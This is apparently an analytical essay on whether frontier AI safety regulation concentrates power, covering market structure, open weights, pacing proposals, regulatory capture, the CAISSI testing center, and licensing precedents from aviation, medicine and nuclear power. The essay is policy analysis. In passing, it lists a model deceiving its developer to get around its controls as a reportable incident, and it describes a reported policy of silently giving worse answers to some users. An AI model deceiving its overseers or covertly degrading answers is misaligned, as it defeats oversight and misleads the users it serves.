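| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
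| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, and it may not have been ahead of Google DeepMind. In a natural monopoly, the leading firm would normally be further ahead.

One explanation is that the market has grown along with the cost of competing in it. Suppose that 500 million customers each pay $100 a year more than it costs to serve them. That $50 billion could support five developers that each spend $10 billion a year on development. If development costs rise to $25 billion and the market stays the same size, it can support only two. If the market also grows two and a half times, it can still support five. The real number would be lower, because competition would push prices down. Anthropic's revenue has recently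 grown even faster than its costs. According to Tully, its revenue was less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in late 2025, but about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Early leads have not lasted either. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing that year, but nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It had 950 customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2025, and its October 2026 prospectus reports 11,900. Those customers could leave too, since *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. But Anthropic had help catching up from Amazon and Google, which invested billions in it and supply much of its computing,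 so some apparent rivals have a stake in one another's success.

Followers can also develop models for much less. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on computation for research over a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. A follower may be able to skip many experiments because leaders have already shown what works. In the earlier example, a follower that spends $1 billion on development instead of $10 billion has an average cost of $110 with 20 million customers, which is much closer to the large developer's $80.

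If followers save money by skipping experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research computation on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, having spent 23% compared with OpenAI's roughly 10%, but Z.ai spent 12%, which hardly differs from OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies. MiniMax may also have saved money through distillation, since Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

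Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of computation is plummeting because chips and software keep improving, but that total spending is still rising because people use AI so much more. Cheaper computation makes it easier to match last year's frontier model, but does little to help a company build next year's, since its rivals get the same savings and spend them on larger models. Demand can also grow faster than costs fall for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% in the first months of the year.

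Revenue is much more concentrated than capability. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the frontier, but Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of language models through paid interfaces. The article was written by an employee of Reflection, which develops open models. Vipra and Korinek had predicted this pattern of a few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

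The frontier may also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's capacity tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, and growth at that rate would soon require more chips than anyone plans to make. But it shows how quickly five rivals could become two without any new law. As of late 2026, the evidence supports a modest version of Amodei's claim: without regulation, frontier AI is an oligopoly, and nobody knows whether it will remain one.

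### Whether open weights only help those who own chips

Critics would answer that open weights can remedy such an oligopoly. Amodei accepts that they help somewhat but thinks they mostly shift power to "those with the most compute and chips", by which he means roughly the frontier developers and perhaps the hardware suppliers. His argument is economically sound, because if everybody can have the model for free, the chips to run it become the scarce part, and whoever controls them can charge for their use. But training a model, running it and modifying it require very different amounts of computing.

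Training a new frontier model takes the most computing power, and published weights help least with it. Yet even for training, owning chips is not decisive. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and they have trained the best open models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips themselves. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, against revenue of $16.3 billion, because it rents nearly everything. So if power follows the ownership of chips, most of it belongs to the companies Anthropic rents from. Amodei's description is accurate for Google, which owns chips and develops frontier models, but not for his own company, Anthropic.

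Running a model is cheap for somebody who wants only a few answers. A small business can rent chips by the hour to run an open model, and if one supplier raises its prices, the business can move the model to another. With a closed model, it would have to pay the higher price or switch to a different model.

Amodei's claim is much stronger for an organization that wants to run AI on a vast scale. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions using efficient open models. A company with a tenth of that memory could run at least three million frontier agents. A university with the same model might manage a few hundred, and publishing the weights wouldn't change that ratio.

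Modifying a model takes far less computing than training one, so open weights spread the power to modify models most widely. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records without asking the developer. As an example of relying on a developer instead, Konwinski describes a policy that Anthropic adopted and then reversed after researchers objected. It allowed Anthropic's product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI system. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. A researcher who runs an open model on rented chips doesn't have to trust a developer not to do this.

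Amodei is therefore mostly right about who can build the next frontier model and who can deploy millions of agents. But Howard's complaint was largely about the freedom to study and change a model's internals, which open weights give even to people who own hardly any chips.

### What rules can add

Even if AI concentrates power without regulation, regulation could concentrate it further. Kahn argues that regulation is not the main reason the car industry is somewhat concentrated. That is plausible, but a minor cause can still add to concentration. Vipra and Korinek themselves warned that compliance costs can entrench large companies.

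In the formula, a compliance cost R raises the average cost from F/q + c to (F + R)/q + c. The hypothetical $25 million-a-year compliance team would add 0.25% to a $10 billion development budget, but about 12% to the $216 million that Z.ai spent on computation for research. Revenue thresholds are meant to spare companies like Z.ai this expense, and they probably do spare them the cost of paperwork.

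A power to delay releases could do more damage. If a regulator delays a follower's model for six months, the follower has already paid F but has no customers, and the model may be out of date by the time it goes on sale. A leader with other products can survive the delay more easily.

Existing concentration also makes any further concentration more harmful. Losing one competitor matters much more in an industry with five than in one with 500. Critics can therefore accept all of Amodei's facts and conclude that governments should be especially careful about regulating such a market. His reply answers the charge that regulation *caused* the concentration, but to answer the charge that regulation would worsen it, advocates need to show that their rules have little effect on competition or improve it.

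### Slowing the leaders

Amodei claims that some rules would make frontier AI less concentrated. His main example is the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026. Under the petition, as Anthropic reads it, governments would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Amodei wrote that this would hurt the leading companies' business interests and help their challengers, including developers of open models.

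Whether it would help them depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a follower is four months behind two leaders and all three would otherwise progress at the same speed.

| Who slows to half speed | Result |
|---|---|
| Both leaders, but not the follower | The follower catches up after eight months |
| All three | The follower never catches up, and needs eight months instead of four to reach the leaders' current level |
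| One leader | After a year, the other leader is six months of progress ahead of it |

The top row is Anthropic's version. It assumes the follower can maintain its pace, which may be optimistic if it has been learning from the leaders' models. Once the follower catches up, the rule would have to apply to it as well.

The middle row shows the outcome that critics fear, in which a slowdown freezes the ranking. The petition does not rule it out. In the text, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, the employees ask for tools to pace "frontier-wide progress" but do not specify who would have to slow down. They were asking for the option to slow down later, so specifying this may have seemed premature, but it determines whether the policy helps challengers.

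Even in Anthropic's version, a follower would catch up with the leaders in capability but still lack their customers, reserved chips and money. Anthropic alone had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public.

A shared slowdown also probably wouldn't hurt the leaders. They spend heavily on research mainly because their rivals do. If they all cut back together, each could save money without falling behind the others, and customers would pay the same for models that improved more slowly. Anthropic would have to wait for its savings because it has contracts it can't cancel. Companies that privately agreed to this would be acting like a cartel.

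On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, and the petition was addressed to the government. A private agreement to delay models would be much harder to defend. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

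In 2023, Vipra and Korinek called for competition regulators to give clear guidance on which safety agreements are allowed, because companies might need to cooperate to avoid a dangerous race but could also collude, for example by agreeing to test one another's models leniently. Guidance seems better than a broad exemption because it leaves regulators free to object. A government order to slow down would be better still, since nobody would have to trust the companies' motives and officials could write the order to apply only to the leading companies.

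The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports other objections to the petition, including one from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who said of the company leaders who signed, "They could just stop." The signatories answer that a company that stops alone loses its place to one that doesn't. That is true, but a company could still slow down a little.

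The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American companies paced themselves. This is especially hard to answer for Anthropic's version, because the developers catching up include the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. The more a slowdown spares followers, the more it helps Chinese companies overtake American ones, and Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful models. He could avoid this by bringing China into the agreement or restricting its access to chips. A rule that slowed both American leaders and Chinese followers would protect the American lead but do less to reduce concentration.

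### Public computing and a research commons

If scale is the main cause of concentration, governments could act on it directly without relying on safety rules. Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to look closely at ties between AI developers and their cloud suppliers. Their examples included a contract that made Microsoft the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI, which now rents from several companies, including Amazon and Google.

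A government could also pay for computing that universities and small companies can use, but matching the frontier this way would be very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Britain has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, according to Kahn. Even if all of that went into a one-gigawatt data center, it would cover about 4% of the construction cost.

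Staying a few months behind the frontier costs less than leading it. A government could fund a serious public research program for roughly what Z.ai spent on computation for research in 2024–25. It would have to keep increasing the budget as the frontier moved, and researchers who refused to distill other companies' models might need more money than Z.ai did. But they could examine strong models, test the companies' claims and train people who could then do relevant work without joining a frontier developer.

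Konwinski proposes a research commons that would bring together scientists from many institutions. He wants it to have frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and funding from governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest developers, but hopes that a smaller budget would push its researchers toward new architectures and safety techniques that the companies overlook.

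A commons would mainly address the complaint about research. But unless governments built their own data centers, much of the public money would be spent on computing from the cloud companies that already own most of the chips.

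## Regulation as a democratic check on AI companies

If frontier AI will be an oligopoly with or without safety rules, somebody ought to be able to restrain its companies, and advocates argue that regulation can do this. A few unelected executives already make decisions that affect everyone, and democracies usually restrain powerful private interests by passing laws.

*'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes* in which Amodei said he was uncomfortable with a few people at a few companies making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he supported regulation. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

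In the August 2026 exchange, Amodei used a comparison with courts to explain how a rule could spread power instead of just handing it to officials. A judge has great power over the people in a courtroom, but must apply the same law to rich and poor, give reasons, and accept that a higher court may disagree. Amodei thinks people in Silicon Valley underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes".

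In his June essay, Amodei warned that companies have sometimes grown strong enough to capture the state or behave like one, and gave the example of the East India Company, which had its own army and came to rule much of India. Parliament, some of whose members owned shares in the company, passed its first major law to regulate it in 1773, but the British Crown took over its territories only in 1858. This history is a good argument for acting early. But it also supports the critics' case, because the power passed to the British state and Indians still had no vote on how the state used it. Most people affected by American AI can't vote in American elections either.

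Americans seem to want rules. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The survey predates the break-ins of 2026. Its question did not mention open weights or the risk that rules might strengthen the largest companies, so the result is evidence of support for regulation in general, not for any of the proposals in this dispute.

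### What each tool can make a company do

Anthropic's June 2026 framework includes most of the tools advocates want. Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and wants to release it anyway.

Under the framework, the developer would already have published a safety plan describing how it tests for that risk and decides on releases. Ignoring the plan would be a violation, and a named executive would be accountable. But the developer wrote the plan and can rewrite it. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Publishing the plan lets outsiders notice such a change but doesn't prevent it.

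An outside evaluator would then read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its best models, and publish a review that covers whether the developer had hidden too much from the public. Because a developer might choose the least demanding evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. Few qualified evaluators exist. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's rival proposal, Khan (2026) points out that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Anthropic agrees that this would be ideal.

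The developer would also have 15 days to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. These reports would go to officials but be exempt from public-records laws, so voters would not see them.

Employees see much more of what a company does than evaluators, who see mainly what the company shows them. The framework would require anonymous channels for raising concerns, and would ban retaliation and contracts that stop people from going to the authorities. These protections would make it riskier for a company to lie in its published reports.

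Penalties have to be large to matter. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's summer 2026 rate of $65 billion a year. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations. It doesn't give a percentage, but 1% of $65 billion would be $650 million.

A determined company could accept all of this and still release the model unless someone has the power to block it. The framework describes an agency that could seek a ban on further models until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint leaves out this power. A federal center would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Khan objects that this would make the requirement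 weakest just when the center was busiest. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harms, but lawsuits would come after a catastrophe and couldn't undo it.

### How companies could capture the regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, control over who can enter the market, or limits on substitutes for its product. Butter producers, for example, want governments to suppress margarine.

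Industries often succeed in shaping regulation because the benefits go to a few firms while the costs are spread over everyone else. If a rule costs 100 million customers $10 each and gives five companies $200 million apiece, each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but few customers have enough at stake to read the bill.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that frontier developers will favor rules that newcomers find hard to meet, and that closed developers will try to restrict the open models that compete with theirs. Yann LeCun made this charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. According to Rogelberg, he wrote that people who wanted regulatory capture were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

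But the theory also predicts that companies will weaken any rule that binds them. Amodei said in August that six months earlier most of the industry was still pushing Congress to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal plan to replace it. Khan sees a subtler version of this danger in OpenAI's blueprint, under which Congress could override state laws immediately while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. Developers would then face less regulation than before, even though the new law looked stricter.

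A company's support for a rule can be a sign of capture, and so can its opposition, so neither is good evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from looking at who pays for the rule, who can still enter the market, and whether the regulator can refuse a large company something it wants.

A regulator that depends on companies for its expertise will find it harder to refuse them. Khan thinks a good testing agency will almost unavoidably hire from frontier developers, and so wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before people move between the two. Control over measurement could matter even more than hiring, because companies that help define the test for dangerous self-improvement help decide which models count as dangerous. Khan writes that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime", and would leave the final wording of the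 tests to a public body.

Companies can also influence the legislators who write the law. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. Voters get a contest between two views of regulation, but AI companies or their investors are funding both sides.

### The charge from the left

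Some critics on the left think the quarrel between open and closed models misses the point because the companies keep their power whichever side wins. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026), Tim Scott argues that the July letter in support of open weights would spread AI more deeply through the economy and public life, while the "Pacing the Frontier" petition could make a few frontier companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules".

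The concern about who defines the dangers is reasonable, and much the same as Khan's. Khan also notes that OpenAI's blueprint limits "safety" to catastrophic risks, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. That limit is both defensible and convenient for the company. Anthropic's framework is similarly narrow. A testing agency could carry it out perfectly while a few companies came to dominate the labor market.

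Advocates can reply that one law doesn't have to do everything. Anthropic would let states keep regulating matters outside catastrophic risk, and would oppose overriding state law unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its framework. In his essay, Amodei also suggests wage insurance and, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, long-term income support, which taxes on relevant companies could help fund. These two measures would share the gains from AI more widely but would not change who controls the technology.

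### Safeguards against the regulator

Anthropic's framework also sets out ways to keep a regulator from abusing its power. It offers them as options that legislators can combine:

- **Court enforcement.** The agency would have to sue to get a penalty or a ban. In an emergency it might act first, but its order would lapse if a court did not uphold it.
- **Action only on listed violations.** The agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or denied enough access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own view of the risk.
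- **Equal treatment and quick judicial review.** Models with the same capabilities would face the same standards, and a developer could challenge a penalty or ban in a fast-track procedure.

Critics use "capture" for several different problems, and the safeguards deal with some much better than others.

| Safeguard | Rules that shut out rivals | A regulator too soft on large companies | Political favoritism |
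|---|---|---|---|
| Court enforcement | Helps little | Could make it worse, because suing is slow and expensive | Helps a lot |
| Listed violations only | Helps somewhat, because officials can't invent new demands | Could make it worse, because the agency depends on the evaluator's findings | Helps a lot |
| Equal treatment and quick review | Helps somewhat, but equal costs are still harder on smaller firms | Helps little, because only developers can use the fast-track challenge | Prevents unfair punishment better than unfair leniency |

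Suppose an evaluator with good credentials and full access wrongly concludes that a model is safe, and the agency's own scientists disagree. The agency could do nothing under the rule about listed violations. The same rule would also stop an official from blocking a model because its maker had offended the president. Giving officials the freedom to correct a lenient evaluator also gives them some freedom to punish a company they dislike.

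Amodei's essay also proposes that any person or organization facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government uses against them. That could help a small developer in a dispute with a regulator, and would help ordinary citizens too.

A confidential bill that Anthropic drafted for members of Congress, leaked in October 2026, shows how safeguards against overreach can end up protecting the industry. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The June framework's wording was similar to SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but it did not require the risk to be imminent before a model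 could be blocked. A developer might argue that a model able to help with a pandemic weapon poses no imminent risk until somebody is known to be planning an attack.

The draft also let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have had a reason to favor the developer. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

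Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were furious about the company's draft bill, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argues that circulating a bill shows what you are asking for, so the draft suggests that Anthropic would accept a bad compromise.

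The episode fits poorly with Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants rules so strict that only it can meet them. It better supports the opposite worry, that a large company will support regulation in public and then ask for a mild version.

### The testing center and the White House

The United States already has a small testing body where these safeguards could be tried. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing under voluntary agreements. It can't block a model, so it has little room for the overreach that Anthropic's safeguards are meant to prevent. But the administration has found other ways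 to control it.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June 2026 officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a presidential order on testing. American testers still joined British ones in publishing the July evaluation of Kimi K3, but that was a Chinese model. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office had praised the center's public work comparing Chinese models with American ones. If the center published only its findings about foreign models, it would do little to check American companies.

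In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of November 8 carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director. The administration had hired and fired one within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center's budget was $10 million a year, lower than the figure Trahan's office gave and about an eighth of what its British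 counterpart gets. OpenAI spent roughly 500 times the center's annual budget on computation for research in 2024.

None of Anthropic's safeguards would have prevented this. The White House only had to influence whom the staff answered to and what they published, without punishing a company unfairly or defying a court. As Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, the center's responsibilities are not written into law, so there was little to enforce.

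A defender of the White House could reasonably reply that the president is elected and the center's experts are not. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. But voters can judge how a president handles dangerous models only if they can see the test results. The case for an independent testing body is easier to make if the body only informs the public than if it also decides which models people may use.

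A law could guarantee the center's funding and require it to publish its findings. The framework would also help by requiring developers and outside evaluators to publish their own reports, even if the government's testers published nothing. But the framework doesn't require the agency to sue when it finds a violation. A president who was friendly with a company could have the agency leave that company alone, and nobody outside the agency would have a clear way to object.

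Safeguards on a new agency would not limit the government's older powers either. Two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two of the company's models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon's point of contact for its safety concerns about Anthropic was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. A company with that kind of access can bypass a regulator's fair procedures. To make a testing law the normal way of restricting a model, Congress would also have to limit the use of other powers for the same purpose.

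### Safety advocates against Anthropic

Safety advocates and Anthropic were never quite one party, though critics often treat them that way, and by November 2026 they were plainly separate. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the movement that helped create it.

On November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that the technology could concentrate power, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories include Dan Hendrycks, whose work on proliferation supports much of the case for restricting dangerous models, and the leaders of several groups that want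 a pause in AI development.

The signatories also include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said that the signatories disagree on almost everything but all see danger in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". So the charge that safety can be an excuse for concentrating power now comes from leading safety advocates as well as their opponents. Some signatories would respond by stopping Anthropic and its rivals from building more powerful models, while others would rather give everyone models as good as Anthropic's.

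## Aviation, medicines, nuclear power and finance as precedents

Many safety advocates, whether or not they trust Anthropic, make the same argument for licensing. Governments already stop companies from selling an airliner or a medicine until it passes tests, and these advocates say nobody thinks this has given Boeing or Pfizer control of the world.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants AI rules based on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified outside body would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

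Cars are an odd item on that list, because American carmakers don't need permission to sell a new model. They certify that it meets federal standards themselves, and the government can order a recall later. The table shows how American licensing works for aircraft, medicines and two other industries that people compare with AI.

| | Aircraft | Medicines | Nuclear reactors | Stockbroking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
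| What needs approval | Each design, then each factory and aircraft | Each drug, for a stated use | Each plant | Each firm and its brokers |
| Who tests | Mostly the manufacturer, with some of its engineers acting for the FAA | The company, in trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews | The company, while the regulator checks its calculations and inspects the plant | FINRA, the industry's own regulator |
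| Evidence | Analysis, ground tests and test flights | Laboratory and animal tests, then three phases of human trials | Safety analysis, including the estimated chance of an accident | Business plans, capital, staff records and exams |
| Usual time | 5–9 years for a new design, 3–5 for a changed one | 7–8 years, of which the FDA's final review takes about one or less | About four years for the Vogtle plant in Georgia | Up to 180 days |
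| How approval ends | The FAA can ground a design at once | The company withdraws the drug, or the FDA does so after a hearing | The regulator can order a shutdown | FINRA can suspend or expel a firm, subject to government review |

### Airliners

Flying has become far safer under this system. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an FAA-style scheme for AI, counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. A collision over Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people, but it involved an army helicopter in crowded airspace rather than a flaw in the airliner's design. Certification is only part of the reason for the improvement, since better engines, radar, pilot training and crash investigations also helped.

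Boeing and Airbus build nearly all large airliners, mainly because a new airliner costs billions of dollars to develop before the first sale. Critics of licensing might see the duopoly as a warning, but Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s because its TriStar lost money, although the FAA had approved it. Canada's Bombardier won certification for its C Series jet, then ran short of cash and gave Airbus control of the program for a token price. But approval does hold back newer rivals. China's COMAC won certification at home for its C919 in 2022, but in 2025 the head of Europe's regulator said European approval would take another three to six years.

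Certification also favors companies that already have an approved design. According to the FAA, the Boeing 737 MAX took about five years to certify as an amendment to an earlier 737, while a completely new aircraft can take up to nine. Boeing therefore had a reason to keep modifying an airframe from the 1960s. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, could push its nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle like older 737s. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to force down the noses of two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

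The FAA had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing's own engineers. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* explains that these engineers reported to Boeing managers, who relayed the results to the FAA, and that an international review found signs of "undue pressure" from managers concerned about cost and schedule. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the reviewers as saying that delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is adequately involved, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for testing it. The established process was itself inadequate, since the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed it, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports.

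A regulator for AI could easily make the same mistake. The FAA has thousands of safety specialists and decades of experience with airliners, and it still missed a dangerous piece of software. The American center that tests AI models is tiny by comparison. Under Amodei's plan, the testers would at least not report to the developer's managers. But someone in government would still have to know enough to recognize a poor evaluation.

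Once the danger was clear, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. It also took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX jets, and has since decided to return only part of it (FAA, 2025).

### Medicines

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 a new liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. The company that made it had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to provide evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Around 1960, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. Congress then added a requirement in 1962 that companies prove a drug works.

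A company first gives a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to check its safety, and then to up to a few hundred patients. Finally, it tests the drug on hundreds or thousands, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) found that about 12% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. They estimated the average cost of each approved drug at $2.6 billion, including spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public accounts and estimated a median of about $1 billion.

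Few small companies can afford the final trials, so many sell or license their discoveries to large ones. But competition is fierce once a patent expires, because a company selling a copy only has to show that the copy is equivalent to the original. About nine in ten American prescriptions are for these generic drugs. An AI regulator could similarly give a much shorter review to any model no more capable than one already on the market.

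Delays in approving drugs also kill people, though nobody can name the patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, approvals became faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life as a result, and that drugs that later proved unsafe took away 56,000 years at the very most. Faster review was therefore well worth it, although this doesn't show that patients would be better off with no review.

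Withdrawing a drug can be slow as well. In 2020, after a large trial found no benefit, FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. It stayed on the market until 2023.

Medicines differ from AI in who bears the risk. A dying patient may reasonably accept a drug that could kill her, but people who die in an engineered pandemic never agreed to the release of the model that helped cause it. This justifies more caution about a few extreme dangers than the FDA shows about most drugs. Advocates still have to account for what people lose while they wait for a useful model.

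### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can't test a reactor by letting it melt down, so it relies heavily on calculation. Its target is a chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Worldwide, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record is a reason to be wary of approving AI models based on risk calculations, although it isn't a fair test of the American target because four of the five cores were outside the United States.

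Even so, nuclear power has killed very few people for the electricity it produces. Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution.

The American industry nearly stopped anyway. Utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for three decades. Georgia's utilities finished two new reactors at Vogtle in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at a total cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

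Regulation was only part of the cause. Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. After the accident, new safety requirements forced builders to redesign half-finished plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only some of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that its construction costs fell over several decades while it repeatedly built the same few designs.

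Halting nuclear power also causes deaths. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so by the figures above, replacing it with coal would kill about 200 people a year, or fewer where coal plants have good filters. Supporters of a pause in frontier AI might accept a similar halt, since they want development to stop. Amodei can't, because he expects AI to cure diseases and wants only dangerous models held back.

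Rules that change while a model is being developed are a particular risk for AI, because the tests are so new. In aviation, the regulator and the manufacturer agree on the standards at the start, and according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the agreement lasts five years for a large airliner. An AI developer would also benefit from knowing the tests before it spends billions of dollars on a model. But freezing AI tests for five years would be unwise, and even tests frozen for several months might miss a newly discovered danger.

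### FINRA and the proposed AI standards body

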